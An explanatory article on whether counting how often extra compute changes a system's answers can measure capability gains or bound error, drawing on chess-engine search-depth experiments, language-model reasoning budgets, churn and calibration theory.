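# Measuring Capability Gains by How Often More Compute Changes a System's Answer

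## What it means for more compute to change an answer

A computer system sometimes gives one answer to a question after a little computation and a different answer after more. In a game from the 2008 world chess championship, for example, Vladimir Kramnik captured on the square d4 with his knight, and Viswanathan Anand's replies won the game. In *Depth of Satisficing*, Regan (2015) ran the chess program Stockfish 6 on this position at increasing search depths. At depths 9 to 14, the program rated the capture as good for Kramnik. At depth 15, it found a knight move by Anand that refutes the whole line, and rated the capture as a mistake.

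An evaluator can repeat this comparison over many questions and count. The change rate is the share of questions on which a system's answer at a larger compute budget differs from its answer at a smaller one:

change rate = (questions on which the two answers differ) ÷ (all questions asked)

A compute budget is how much computation the system may use on one question. Evaluators measure it in search depth, samples, money or tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. They can calculate a change rate without knowing the right answers, which makes it attractive where there is no ground truth, meaning no independent record of those answers. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* points out, for instance, that grandmasters cannot usefully grade the moves of programs that beat them.

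Predictive churn is an older, similar measure in machine learning, but it compares two separately trained models instead of one model at two budgets. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that is right on 90% of examples and a successor that is right on 91%. If the successor gets right everything the first model did, the two can differ on as little as 1% of examples. If they have no errors in common, they differ on 19%.

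People who count changes usually want to know something else, such as how much more often the system is right at the larger budget (the gain from extra compute), how capable it is, or how reliable one particular answer is.

Chess programmers have treated the number of changed answers as a sign of improvement. A contributor to the forum thread *Ponder hit rate of the "Litos" to Rybka 3/4* argued that if answers change at a constant rate with each extra step of search depth, each step brings a constant gain, provided that deeper scores are more accurate. That assumption can fail with language models. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, put the same 200 questions to two models at low and high reasoning effort. OpenAI's Sol went from 59.5% to 74.0% correct, and Google's Gemini went from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol must have changed at least 29 answers and Gemini at least 15,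 but a count of changes alone would not show that Sol improved and Gemini got worse.

Capability is even harder to infer from how often the answer changes. In *Best move never changes*, a programmer posting as Henk complained that an engine's preferred move almost never changed at the deepest levels of search, and suspected a bug. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, agreed that this looked wrong, since it suggested that the extra depth was revealing nothing new. Yet a very strong engine that had already found the best move would also rarely change its choice. A system whose answers never change could have any level of accuracy, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) notes for churn.

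The change rate is an average over a set of questions, and the rate for a single question can differ greatly from that average. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives an extreme example, picked for its high variance. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every sample.

### Three ways of adding compute

In chess, more compute mostly means deeper search. The program lists its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on down to some depth. Programmers measure this depth in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. An evaluation function scores the positions at the final depth, largely by material (a pawn is worth 1, a knight 3). The program then uses minimax to work backwards from these scores, taking the highest wherever it is to move and the lowest wherever the opponent is. Suppose move X wins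 a pawn but allows a reply that wins a knight, while move Y neither wins nor loses material. At one ply, X scores +1 and Y scores 0, so the program chooses X. At two plies, X scores −2 and Y still scores 0, so it chooses Y.

Chess programs search to depth 1, then depth 2, then depth 3, and so on, which is called iterative deepening. Regan observes that they often go to depth 20 and beyond, by which point the scores have mostly settled. Each round ends with a best move, so the log of one long search contains a series of answers at increasing compute budgets. This makes chess a convenient source of data on changed answers.

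Chess also has a measure of strength, the Elo rating, that doesn't require anyone to know the best move. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. In its common form, a player rated D points higher has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is 64% for a 100-point lead. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the top machine rating passed the top human rating in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 and Garry Kasparov 2851. Ratings are relative to the pool of opponents, so ratings from a computer list and a human list are only roughly comparable.

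Language models can use more compute in other ways. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines test-time compute as extra computation used to answer a specific query after training. The simplest form is to ask the model the same question again. A model normally picks each token at random from a set of weighted options, so its answers can differ. The answer it gives most often over many samples is its modal answer. Self-consistency takes several samples and returns the most common answer. If three samples give A, B and B, it returns B. If six more samples bring the totals to five As and four Bs, the answer changes to A. Zhao warns that this method fails when many samples share one misconception.

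The remaining method is to let the model work for longer before it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, and the budget limits how many tokens those steps may take. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026), for example, sets the budget through budget forcing. If the model tries to finish early, the experimenter appends the word "Wait", and when the budget runs out, the experimenter inserts the marker that ends the reasoning. Commercial models more often offer named levels such as low, medium and high. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that models implement the same levels differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss learned in training to follow an effort keyword, whereas Qwen3 has its reasoning interrupted at a limit, so "high" on one model is no guide to "high" on another.

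A model can also use its compute budget for search with checking. It generates several partial solutions, a checker scores them, and the search drops the low-scoring ones. The answer may then change because the search found a better candidate or because the checker scored a worse one higher.

### Choices that alter the count

Two evaluators can study the same system and correctly report quite different change rates. One reason is that they may increase the budget by different amounts, such as one more ply, a doubling or a tenfold increase. Even a fixed step becomes a smaller relative increase as the budget grows. Zhou and colleagues raised their budget from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. The first step doubled the budget and the last added about 3%, so a change rate that falls over that range may partly reflect the shrinking relative steps.

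The choice of questions also affects how often answers appear to change. A contributor to the Computer Chess Club message board who signed as Andrew observed that engines search easy positions, such as forced recaptures, two or more plies deeper than others. Those positions then make up most of the ones counted at great depth, and their best move does not change. Hyatt and other experimenters left forced positions out for this reason.

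The number of changes also depends on what counts as a different answer. In the thread *easy-hard moves (again)*, Hyatt described chess positions in which the best move cycles from one round to the next because several moves have nearly the same score. Each switch adds a change, although it matters little which move is chosen. Heinz (1999) therefore separately counted the chess program DarkThought's fresh best moves, those it had not ranked first at any shallower depth. The same problem arises with free text. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned search queries written by a model into vectors and treated two queries as the same answer when their cosine similarity reached 0.9. With a stricter threshold, they would have found more changes.

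Datta and colleagues also show that the number of changes depends heavily on how they are tracked. They stopped a model after each sentence of its reasoning and forced it to answer. On multiple-choice questions, the small model Qwen3-4B switched answers an average of 3.59 times per question. When they counted only switches in which the new answer persisted over several consecutive sentences, the average fell to 0.61. Comparing only the first and last answers misses both changes in a sequence such as C, B, C.

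Sampling noise is probably the biggest problem, because some answers would have changed even if the evaluator had rerun the system at the *same* budget. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave AI agents identical simulated data in repeated runs. Two runs reached different conclusions 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero does not remove the problem. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge which of two fixed responses was better on 500 prompts, then reran the unchanged set-up at temperature zero. The overall score moved by about one point, yet 21.2% of the outcomes changed. Outcomes changed on 43.4% of the prompts where the judge had called a tie, but on only about 5% of those where its preference was strongest.

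A change rate between two budgets therefore needs a same-budget baseline, the change rate between two runs at one budget. Each budget needs its own, since noise can differ between them; Yorke's repeats ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% across eight sets of instructions. Her correction, made for changed instructions, carries over to changed budgets:

excess = change rate between budgets − average of the two same-budget rates

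In one of her comparisons, 41.6% of outcomes differed between the two set-ups. Between repeats of the same set-up, 21.2% differed for one and 5.6% for the other. Subtracting the average of these two rates, 13.4%, leaves an excess of 28.2 percentage points.

The correction can leave only a small excess even when the model's most common answer changes. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model gives answer i to a question at the small budget, and qᵢ the chance at the large one. Two independent answers, one from each budget, differ with probability 1 − Σpᵢqᵢ. Subtracting the average baseline leaves ½Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)². Suppose extra compute shifts a model from 60% A and 40% B to 40% A and 60% B. The raw change rate is 52% and the baseline is 48%, so the excess is only 4 points, even though the most common answer has switched from A to B. Such a shift is easy to miss with one sample per budget, but comparing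 the most common answers over many samples would reveal it.

A repeat must also match the original conditions. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied models whose answers a user disputes, and as a control they replayed every conversation without the objection. On their moral questions, models that could see an earlier answer departed from it much less often than independent runs would have. Independent runs would therefore give too high a baseline for an experiment in which the model continues from its own earlier answer.

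A few systems need no correction for rerun noise. The puzzle-solving system in *BDH-CQ* (2026) returned byte-identical output for identical requests. It solved 13 of 400 tasks only at the higher effort setting and 6 only at the lower, and none of those 19 changes are due to rerun noise.

### Ten questions at three budgets

The following made-up example has one system, ten multiple-choice questions with options A to D, and no sampling noise.

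| Question | Right answer | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | C | C | C | C |
| 3 | B | D | D | D |
| 4 | D | A | D | D |
| 5 | B | C | B | B |
| 6 | A | B | A | B |
| 7 | C | A | B | B |
| 8 | D | D | D | B |
| 9 | A | C | C | A |
| 10 | B | D | D | C |

A change is helpful if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and harmful if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Zhou and colleagues call these positive and negative flips. An answer can also change from one wrong option to another, except on yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

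| Comparison | Change rate | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to other wrong | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to medium | 40% | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 → 6 |
| Medium to large | 40% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 → 5 |
| Small to large | 60% | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 → 5 |

The change rate is the sum of the three kinds of change, while the gain in accuracy is the helpful changes minus the harmful ones. An evaluator without the "right answer" column sees only the total change rates of 40%, 40% and 60%. The two steps look equally productive, even though the score doubled from small to medium and fell from medium to large. Question 6 changed at both steps but doesn't count as a change between small and large, because its answer went back to B. Question 3 is a stable error, a wrong answer that stays the same as compute is added, and an evaluator without labels can't distinguish it from questions 1 and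 2.

*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) describes changes between two wrong answers as benign. They are more of a problem for someone counting changes without labels, because they raise the count without changing accuracy.

Opposite changes also cancel in real data. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) added irrelevant statements to ordering puzzles and found that 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong while 14.6% went from wrong to right. Accuracy hardly moved, although more than a quarter of the answers changed. Sun and colleagues varied compute instead, running GPT-5.6-sol on 89 computer-terminal tasks at its "high" and "xhigh" settings. The xhigh setting solved five tasks that high had failed, but failed eight that high had solved. They ran each task only once per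 setting, and a check with four runs per task on another benchmark found such reversals at about the rate expected by chance, so the net loss of three tasks is weak evidence that xhigh is worse. They also recorded only passes and failures, so the thirteen changes exclude any task that failed at both settings with different faulty solutions. A comparison of the raw outputs would have counted such a task as changed.

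## What a change rate can prove about error

If every question has exactly one right answer, a count of changed answers puts some firm limits on error. Let h, m and w be the shares of questions with a helpful change, a harmful change and a change between wrong answers. As in the ten-question example, the change rate is h + m + w and the accuracy gain is h − m, so accuracy cannot rise or fall by more than the change rate. If 6% of answers change, accuracy has risen or fallen by at most 6 points, and it has risen by the full 6 only if every change was helpful.

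The change rate also implies a minimum amount of error. When a system gives two different answers to a question, at least one of them is wrong. The error rates at the two budgets must therefore add up to at least the change rate, a result that appears as a lemma about pairs of trained models in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. Writing s for the share of stable errors gives the exact relation:

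error at the smaller budget = h + w + s

error at the larger budget = m + w + s

sum of the two = change rate + w + 2s

A change rate of 6% means the error rate is at least 3% at one of the two budgets. It doesn't put a useful upper limit on the error rate, because wrong answers that stay the same at both budgets add to both error rates without affecting the change rate or the gain.

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 answers change, and that 30 of these changes are helpful, 20 are harmful and 10 are between wrong answers. Accuracy rises by ten questions, or one point. The error rate depends on how many of the other 940 answers are stable errors:

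| Stable errors | Error at smaller budget | Error at larger budget | Gain | Change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 3% | 1 point | 6% |
| 360 | 40% | 39% | 1 point | 6% |
| 940 | 98% | 97% | 1 point | 6% |

An evaluator who has only a few expert labels to use could spend them on the 60 changed questions, since the unchanged ones have no effect on the gain. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) describes this practice for successive versions of a classifier and calculates how many changes must be helpful to establish an improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The minimum is 9 of 10 labelled changes, 59 of 100, or 527 of 1,000. In the example above, 30 of the 50 changes that affect accuracy are helpful. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 10% of the time, so the one-point gain is uncertain even with labels. Labelling only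 the changed questions would also miss any stable errors.

Rerunning a system at the same budget does not give a useful upper limit on its error rate either. *Co-Validation* (Madani, Pennock and Flake, 2004) analyzes two classifiers that learn independently and answer yes/no questions. If each has a probability eₓ of being wrong on question x, they disagree on it with probability 2eₓ(1 − eₓ), because one must be right and the other wrong. The average disagreement rate over all questions cannot exceed 2e(1 − e), where e is the overall error rate. A disagreement rate of 6% therefore only places e between 3.1% and 96.9%. The same algebra applies to two independent runs of one system.

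Madani and colleagues describe an extreme case, a classifier that gives the same output for every input. To account for such "weak but stable learners", they replaced their estimate with the error rate on the training data whenever that was higher. This correction requires labels. When they picked training examples at random, the corrected estimate was still below the classifiers' true error on every dataset.

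Language models also make many stable errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Resampling would therefore miss a larger share of the errors in larger models.

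Tan and colleagues also tested a detector that treats varied answers as a sign of error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 at separating right answers from errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. They drew repeated samples instead of raising the compute budget, but a majority vote over those samples would not have corrected any of the self-consistent errors.

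### Adding up all later changes

An upper limit on error does become available if the evaluator makes an assumption about the answers that the system would eventually reach. Suppose that compute rises in steps and that each answer sooner or later settles. If the current answer to a question is wrong and the final one is right, the answer must change at some later step. That question then adds to at least one later change rate. Questions whose final answer is wrong need a separate term:

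error now ≤ sum of all later change rates + error of the final answers

Nobody can run infinitely many steps, so the evaluator has to extrapolate. In the simplest case, each change rate is a fixed fraction r of the one before. If the next change rate is d, the sum is

d + dr + dr² + … = d / (1 − r)

With d = 4% and r = 0.8, the change rates are 4%, 3.2%, 2.56% and so on, which add up to 20%. If all the final answers are right, the system is now wrong on at most 20% of questions.

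Raising r to 0.9 doubles the limit to 40%, but the difference is hard to detect in the first few steps. On 1,000 questions, the first three steps would produce about 40, 32 and 26 changes at r = 0.8, and 40, 36 and 32 at r = 0.9. Random variation in counts of this size could easily hide the difference. The sum of the change rates can also grow without limit even if the rates fall towards zero, as it would if they were 4%, 2%, 1.33%, 1% and so on (4% divided by the step number). It would also grow without limit if rerun noise changed 2% of a system's answers at every step, however large the budget. The counts of changed chess moves that follow give some idea of how quickly change rates fall in practice.

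Answers that change back make the limit looser, because the change and its reversal both add to the sum but leave the answer where it started. Datta and colleagues found about three such short-lived flips per reasoning trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, across all the models they tested. The sum of the change rates over a trace equals the average number of changes per question, so Qwen3-4B's average of 3.59 gives a limit on error of 359%, which doesn't rule out any possible error rate.

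The limit depends on the assumption that the final answers are right. If they are wrong on 30% of questions, the limit in the example rises from 20% to 50%, even though the observed change rates stay the same. The assumption has some basis in chess, where a search that followed every line to the end of the game would find a best move. Longer reasoning by a language model has no comparable guarantee. In one case that Zhou and colleagues examined, the model R1-32B correctly answered 220 to a competition problem at 4,000 tokens, then changed its answer to 198 at 8,000. An evaluator who treated the later answer as correct would have counted the right answer as an error. Majority voting has a similar problem, since with enough samples it settles on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right.

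### Questions with several right answers

Some of these limits fail when a question has more than one right answer, because two different answers can then both be correct. A chess program might switch between two equally good moves in 60 of 1,000 positions when it searches deeper. Its change rate would be 6%, but its error rate could be zero at both depths.

The decomposition then needs a fourth term, u, for changes from one right answer to another:

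change rate = h + m + w + u

The gain is still h − m, so it cannot exceed the change rate. But the two error rates now must only add up to at least the change rate minus u, and an evaluator without labels doesn't know u. Adding up later changes still gives an upper limit, because a wrong answer must change before it can become right. Switches between right answers make that limit higher than necessary.

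Questions with several correct answers are common outside multiple-choice tests. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes models that learn to give several answers at once, and its tasks include medical cases with several reference diagnoses and programming problems that different algorithms solve. Grouping equivalent answers before counting is a partial remedy. For example, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) treat "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as one answer in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Grouping by meaning would still count two different working programs as two answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) allows for this with a set of acceptable answers to each question, but an evaluator who has such a set already has ground truth.

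### When disagreement equals error

In some experiments, two systems' disagreement rate comes very close to their error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design and counted the test images on which the two disagreed. If each classifier is wrong on 34% of images, the two could disagree on anywhere from 0% (if they make identical mistakes) to 68% (if they are never wrong on the same image). The observed disagreement rates were much closer to 34%. The figures below are averages over 100 networks of a standard type, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

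| What differed between the two networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration, which is agreement between stated or implied probabilities and actual frequencies of being right. If a very large number of such networks are trained to form an ensemble, the share that label an image a cat is the ensemble's implied probability that it shows a cat. The ensemble is calibrated if, among images that 70% of the networks label cats, 70% are cats, and likewise for every other percentage and class. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the ensemble is calibrated, the expected disagreement between two of its networks equals the expected error of one.

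The proof is short with only two classes, say cats and dogs. It starts with all the images that a fraction q of the networks label as cats.

1. Two networks picked at random disagree on such an image if one answers "cat" and the other "dog". The probability is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
2. By calibration, a share q of these images are cats. A random network mislabels a cat with probability 1 − q, which contributes q(1 − q) to the error rate.
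3. The remaining 1 − q are dogs, which a random network mislabels with probability q. They contribute (1 − q)q, so the error rate is also 2q(1 − q).

The two rates are equal for every q, so they are equal over the whole set of images. For images with q = 0.7, both are 42%. The error rate here is that of one network picked at random. A majority vote of the ensemble would label all the images with q = 0.7 as cats and be wrong on only 30% of them.

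With more classes, the idea is that in a calibrated ensemble the true label is distributed like the answer of one more network. On average, a network therefore differs from the true label as often as it differs from another network. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives this equality from a result about bias and variance instead, but also assumes calibration.

Jiang and colleagues prove that when calibration is imperfect, the gap between disagreement and error cannot exceed a particular measure of calibration error. In the first row of the table, the gap is 1.2 points and the limit is 4.4. When only the starting weights differ, the gap is 3.0 points and the limit is 9.8.

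How closely the disagreement rate matches the error rate also depends on what differs between the two networks. The classifiers in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* were wrong on 8.2% to 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images in all of its tests on ordinary processors. With nothing held fixed between training runs, two classifiers disagreed on 8.0% of images, close to their error rate. With the same starting weights, they disagreed on 5.7%. Disagreement fell to zero when the experimenters removed every source of randomness, although the classifiers were as inaccurate as before.

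Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that using the theorem to estimate error without labels is circular. Checking that an ensemble is calibrated on new questions requires the right answers, and an evaluator who has those can measure the error directly. The evaluator could instead assume that calibration carries over from one dataset to another. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, evaluating them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds pictures of the same classes from another source. On both sets, calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weaker on data from a new source and on questions where the networks disagree, which are the cases where an evaluator most needs it.

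The same experiment gives some support for using disagreement as a practical estimate of error. The error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off even as calibration kept getting worse. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the pattern is real but that the calibration measures do not explain it. Jiang and colleagues had also found the pattern on some unfamiliar images. They trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on others. For networks pretrained on a large image collection, disagreement failed to match error in only three pairings of styles, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. They accept the point about circularity and list it among their caveats.

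### One model at two budgets

None of this lets us treat a change rate between budgets as an error rate. Besides calibration, Kirsch and Gal's proof requires that the two answers to a question be independent and come from the same probability distribution.

Extra compute is supposed to alter the distribution of answers. If it lowers the error rate from 40% to 10%, the change rate can't equal both error rates. The two runs also aren't independent when the larger one continues from the smaller one, as in iterative deepening or when a model extends its own reasoning. If the larger run keeps the earlier answer on 94% of questions, the change rate is 6%, whether the system was wrong on 4% of questions or 40%.

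Calibration also fails for a chess program that returns the same move on every run, unless the program is never wrong, because its implied probability for that move is 100%.

Two samples from a language model at the *same* budget come closer to meeting the conditions. Jiang and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers a single calibrated network, if the two answers are drawn independently from its probabilities. The rate at which such samples disagree is the same-budget baseline, which an evaluator normally subtracts from the change rate as noise. For a calibrated model, that baseline would be an estimate of the error rate.

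Whether language models are calibrated in this way depends on how they were trained and how they answer. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They used the share of answers that matched the most common one as the model's confidence, and compared it with how often the most common answer was right. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly all well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Many models with further training to follow instructions were overconfident. Reasoning step by step before answering also worsened calibration on the mathematics problems, even in base models.

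Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training to predict text rewards a model for matching its confidence to its accuracy, but that the model can do this only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely each final answer is. On a hard mathematics problem it can't, because it hasn't yet done the reasoning that produces the answer. Spending extra compute on reasoning is useful for the same reason, since it can lead to a better answer than the model could have given immediately.

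The resulting bias can make disagreement overstate or understate error. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of samples and the same wrong answer in the other 40%. Two samples then disagree 48% of the time, which overstates the 40% error rate of a single sample, while a majority vote would be right every time. Nakkiran and colleagues found this kind of underconfidence when base models reasoned through grade-school mathematics. An overconfident model might give its modal answer to yes/no questions in 90% of samples, but that answer might be right on only 60% of the questions. Its samples would then disagree 18% of the time, although 42% of them would be wrong. Even good results in these tests would not fully establish the theorem's condition, which concerns the probabilities of all the answers, not just the modal one.

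An evaluator can learn more by comparing several different models. Suppose three models answer yes/no questions and, given the right answer, a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more or less likely. If they are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions. These agreement rates give three equations for three unknown accuracies, whereas two models give only one equation for two unknowns. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the evaluator must also assume that the models are better than chance.

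In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prove that when questions have three or more options, agreement patterns alone determine each model's accuracy. They assume that a model's accuracy is the same on every question, that its errors fall evenly across the wrong options, and that at least three models differ from random guessing. In a test on 1,560 questions, they used agreement patterns to weight the answers of nine small models. The combined answers were right 76.9% of the time, about as often as with weights fitted to labelled questions. They caution that the estimated accuracies need not match the true ones.

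Comparing different models can reveal stable errors, because the models often make different ones. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Running one model at three compute budgets is a poor substitute, because a misconception learned in training can produce the same wrong answer at all three.

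## Chess experiments that count changes of best move

In 1985, Newborn, a computer scientist at McGill University, introduced a way of studying chess programs without having them play games. He had Belle, a chess machine that had been world computer champion, search each of 447 positions from real games to a depth of 11 plies, and counted how often its best move changed from one depth to the next.

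Heinz described Newborn's work in Arsenault's thread *Suggested chess experiment* (1999). Newborn assumed that a new best move found at greater depth should be better than the move it replaced. If so, an extra ply that changes 30% of moves can improve more of a program's play than one that changes 15%. His counts also correlated closely with the results of matches that Belle had played against itself, in which each extra ply added roughly 200 rating points. He therefore hypothesized that a program's playing strength is linked to how often its best move changes as it searches deeper.

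Few researchers used the method at first. Junghanns and colleagues recorded new best moves for two programs, Phoenix and The Turk, on about 1,000 positions, but only to a depth of 9 plies. Hyatt and Newborn (1997) ran Hyatt's program Crafty on 347 new positions to 14 plies. From ply 9 onwards, Crafty found a new best move in about 15% to 17% of searches at each ply, with little decline as depth increased. They concluded that programs would probably keep improving significantly as they searched deeper.

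The steady rate could have been peculiar to Crafty, so Heinz (1998) repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought. The positions came from every seventh move of real games, from move 7 to move 70. Removing duplicates left 343. DarkThought searched each to 14 plies, and Heinz used a script to extract the same information from Crafty's published log. In *Experimental Results* (1999), he notes that his counts for Crafty differed from Hyatt and Newborn's even on the original 347 positions.

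Heinz published separate counts in *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, *Experimental Results for the Middlegame Positions* and *Experimental Results for the Remaining Positions* (all 1999). The percentages below combine these counts for all 343 positions and show fresh moves (those never ranked first before) separately.

| Depth in plies | DarkThought, new best move | DarkThought, fresh | Crafty, new best move | Crafty, fresh |
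|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.3% | 35.3% | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 17.5% | 30.6% | 20.1% |
| 6 | 24.5% | 16.0% | 27.4% | 15.5% |
| 8 | 25.1% | 12.5% | 22.4% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 24.2% | 9.0% | 17.2% | 7.0% |
| 11 | 17.5% | 5.5% | 16.6% | 8.7% |
| 12 | 15.5% | 7.0% | 16.9% | 7.0% |
| 13 | 16.6% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 4.7% |
| 14 | 13.7% | 4.7% | 15.5% | 6.1% |

Both programs changed their best move at an average rate of 16% over plies 11 to 14. Arsenault reasoned from these results that if there is a depth beyond which search finds no better moves, it must be greater than 14 plies. That follows only if the new moves are better, which neither experiment tested. A program could keep switching between two equally good moves long after it had stopped finding improvements, and its change rate would look just as steady.

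### Fresh moves and returns to old ones

Heinz tried to separate new best moves from this kind of switching. Suppose a program prefers move A at depth 1, B at depth 2, A again at depth 3 and C at depth 4. It has changed its best move three times, but only B and C were fresh, because the change at depth 3 was a return to A.

Between plies 9 and 14, DarkThought changed its best move 374 times. About 39% of these changes were to fresh moves, and 30% were returns to the best move from two plies earlier. The rest were returns to moves that had last been best at least three plies earlier. Crafty's 340 changes split similarly, with 39% to fresh moves and 29% to the best move from two plies earlier.

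In his summary, Heinz puts the fresh share at 30–50% of new best moves, regardless of depth. The combined counts broadly agree from ply 7 onwards. At shallower depths, more than half of the new best moves were fresh, as expected when few moves have had a chance to rank first. As a share of all searches, fresh moves fell from 17–20% at ply 4 to an average of 6–7% over plies 11 to 14.

Heinz took the continuing supply of fresh moves as support for Newborn's hypothesis. These moves show that the programs were still considering new candidates at 14 plies, but a fresh move could be just one of several nearly equal options. A return to an old move, which doesn't count as fresh, could correct a serious mistake. For example, a program might find a winning sacrifice at depth 8, wrongly reject it at depth 9 and find it again at depth 10.

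Many of the returns after two plies come from what chess programmers call the odd/even effect. The last move in each line is the program's own when it searches an odd number of plies and its opponent's when the number is even. The side that moves last can gain a small advantage that the other side cannot answer within the search. An attacking move may therefore score best at odd depths and a cautious one at even depths, so the program alternates between them.

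Because of this alternation, the change rate depends heavily on which depths an evaluator compares. DarkThought made 157 changes at depths 9 and 10 combined. In 29 positions, it abandoned its depth-8 move at depth 9 and returned to it at depth 10. Those positions account for 58 of the 157 changes, but a comparison of only depths 8 and 10 would show no change in any of them.

The effect also helps explain why the best move changed less often late in the game. The table below gives averages over plies 9 to 14. The "later" positions come from move 35 onwards and are mostly endgames.

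| Program and phase | New best move | Fresh | Return to the move of two plies earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkThought, opening | 20.1% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| DarkThought, middlegame | 19.9% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| DarkThought, later | 15.1% | 7.2% | 2.6% |
| Crafty, opening | 20.3% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Crafty, middlegame | 17.3% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Crafty, later | 12.8% | 5.6% | 2.8% |

DarkThought changed its best move much less often in the later positions than in the middlegame, although it found fresh moves about as often. Heinz attributes almost all of the drop to fewer returns to the move preferred two plies earlier, and concludes that the odd/even effect weakens when there are fewer pieces on the board. An evaluator who looked only at the total change rate might have wrongly concluded that deeper search found fewer fresh moves in endgames.

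With both programs combined, fresh moves appeared in 7.2% of middlegame searches, 6.8% of opening searches and 6.4% of searches later in the game. These differences are too small to support Heinz's further conclusion, drawn from the higher middlegame rate, that middlegame positions were clearly the hardest for both programs to decide.

### Whether the change rate levels off

Heinz saw no conclusive trend towards fewer new best moves beyond 14 plies, although the drop in DarkThought's change rate to 13.7% at the last ply hinted at one. He later extended the searches and reported in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) that DarkThought still changed its best move roughly 15% of the time at 16 plies.

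Steenhuisen (2005) reached a different conclusion after having Crafty search positions from the earlier experiments to 20 plies and 4,500 opening positions to 18 plies. The chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth, meaning that each extra ply reduced it by a roughly constant proportion. It fell faster for positions closer to the end of the game.

The earlier results are compatible with a slow exponential decline. Crafty's rate fell from 38.8% at ply 2 to 15.5% at ply 14, which is equivalent to an average fall of about 7% per ply, relative to the rate at the ply before. Over a short range, such a decline is hard to distinguish from a constant rate:

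| Number of changes in 343 positions | Ply 11 | Ply 12 | Ply 13 | Ply 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected at a constant 16% | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Expected with a 7% fall per ply | 61 | 56 | 52 | 48 |
| Crafty | 57 | 58 | 50 | 53 |
| DarkThought | 60 | 53 | 57 | 47 |

Both patterns fit the observed counts. A rate of 16% in 343 positions has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, which is as large as the decline over these four plies. With Steenhuisen's 4,500 positions, the margin is about 1 point. His larger sample and deeper searches make his experiment the better guide to the shape of the curve.

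Even with an exponential decline, many changes can remain. If Crafty's rate kept falling by 7% per ply, it would still be almost 10% at ply 20. The changes after ply 14 would eventually average about 1.9 per position, too many for their sum to place any useful limit on error.

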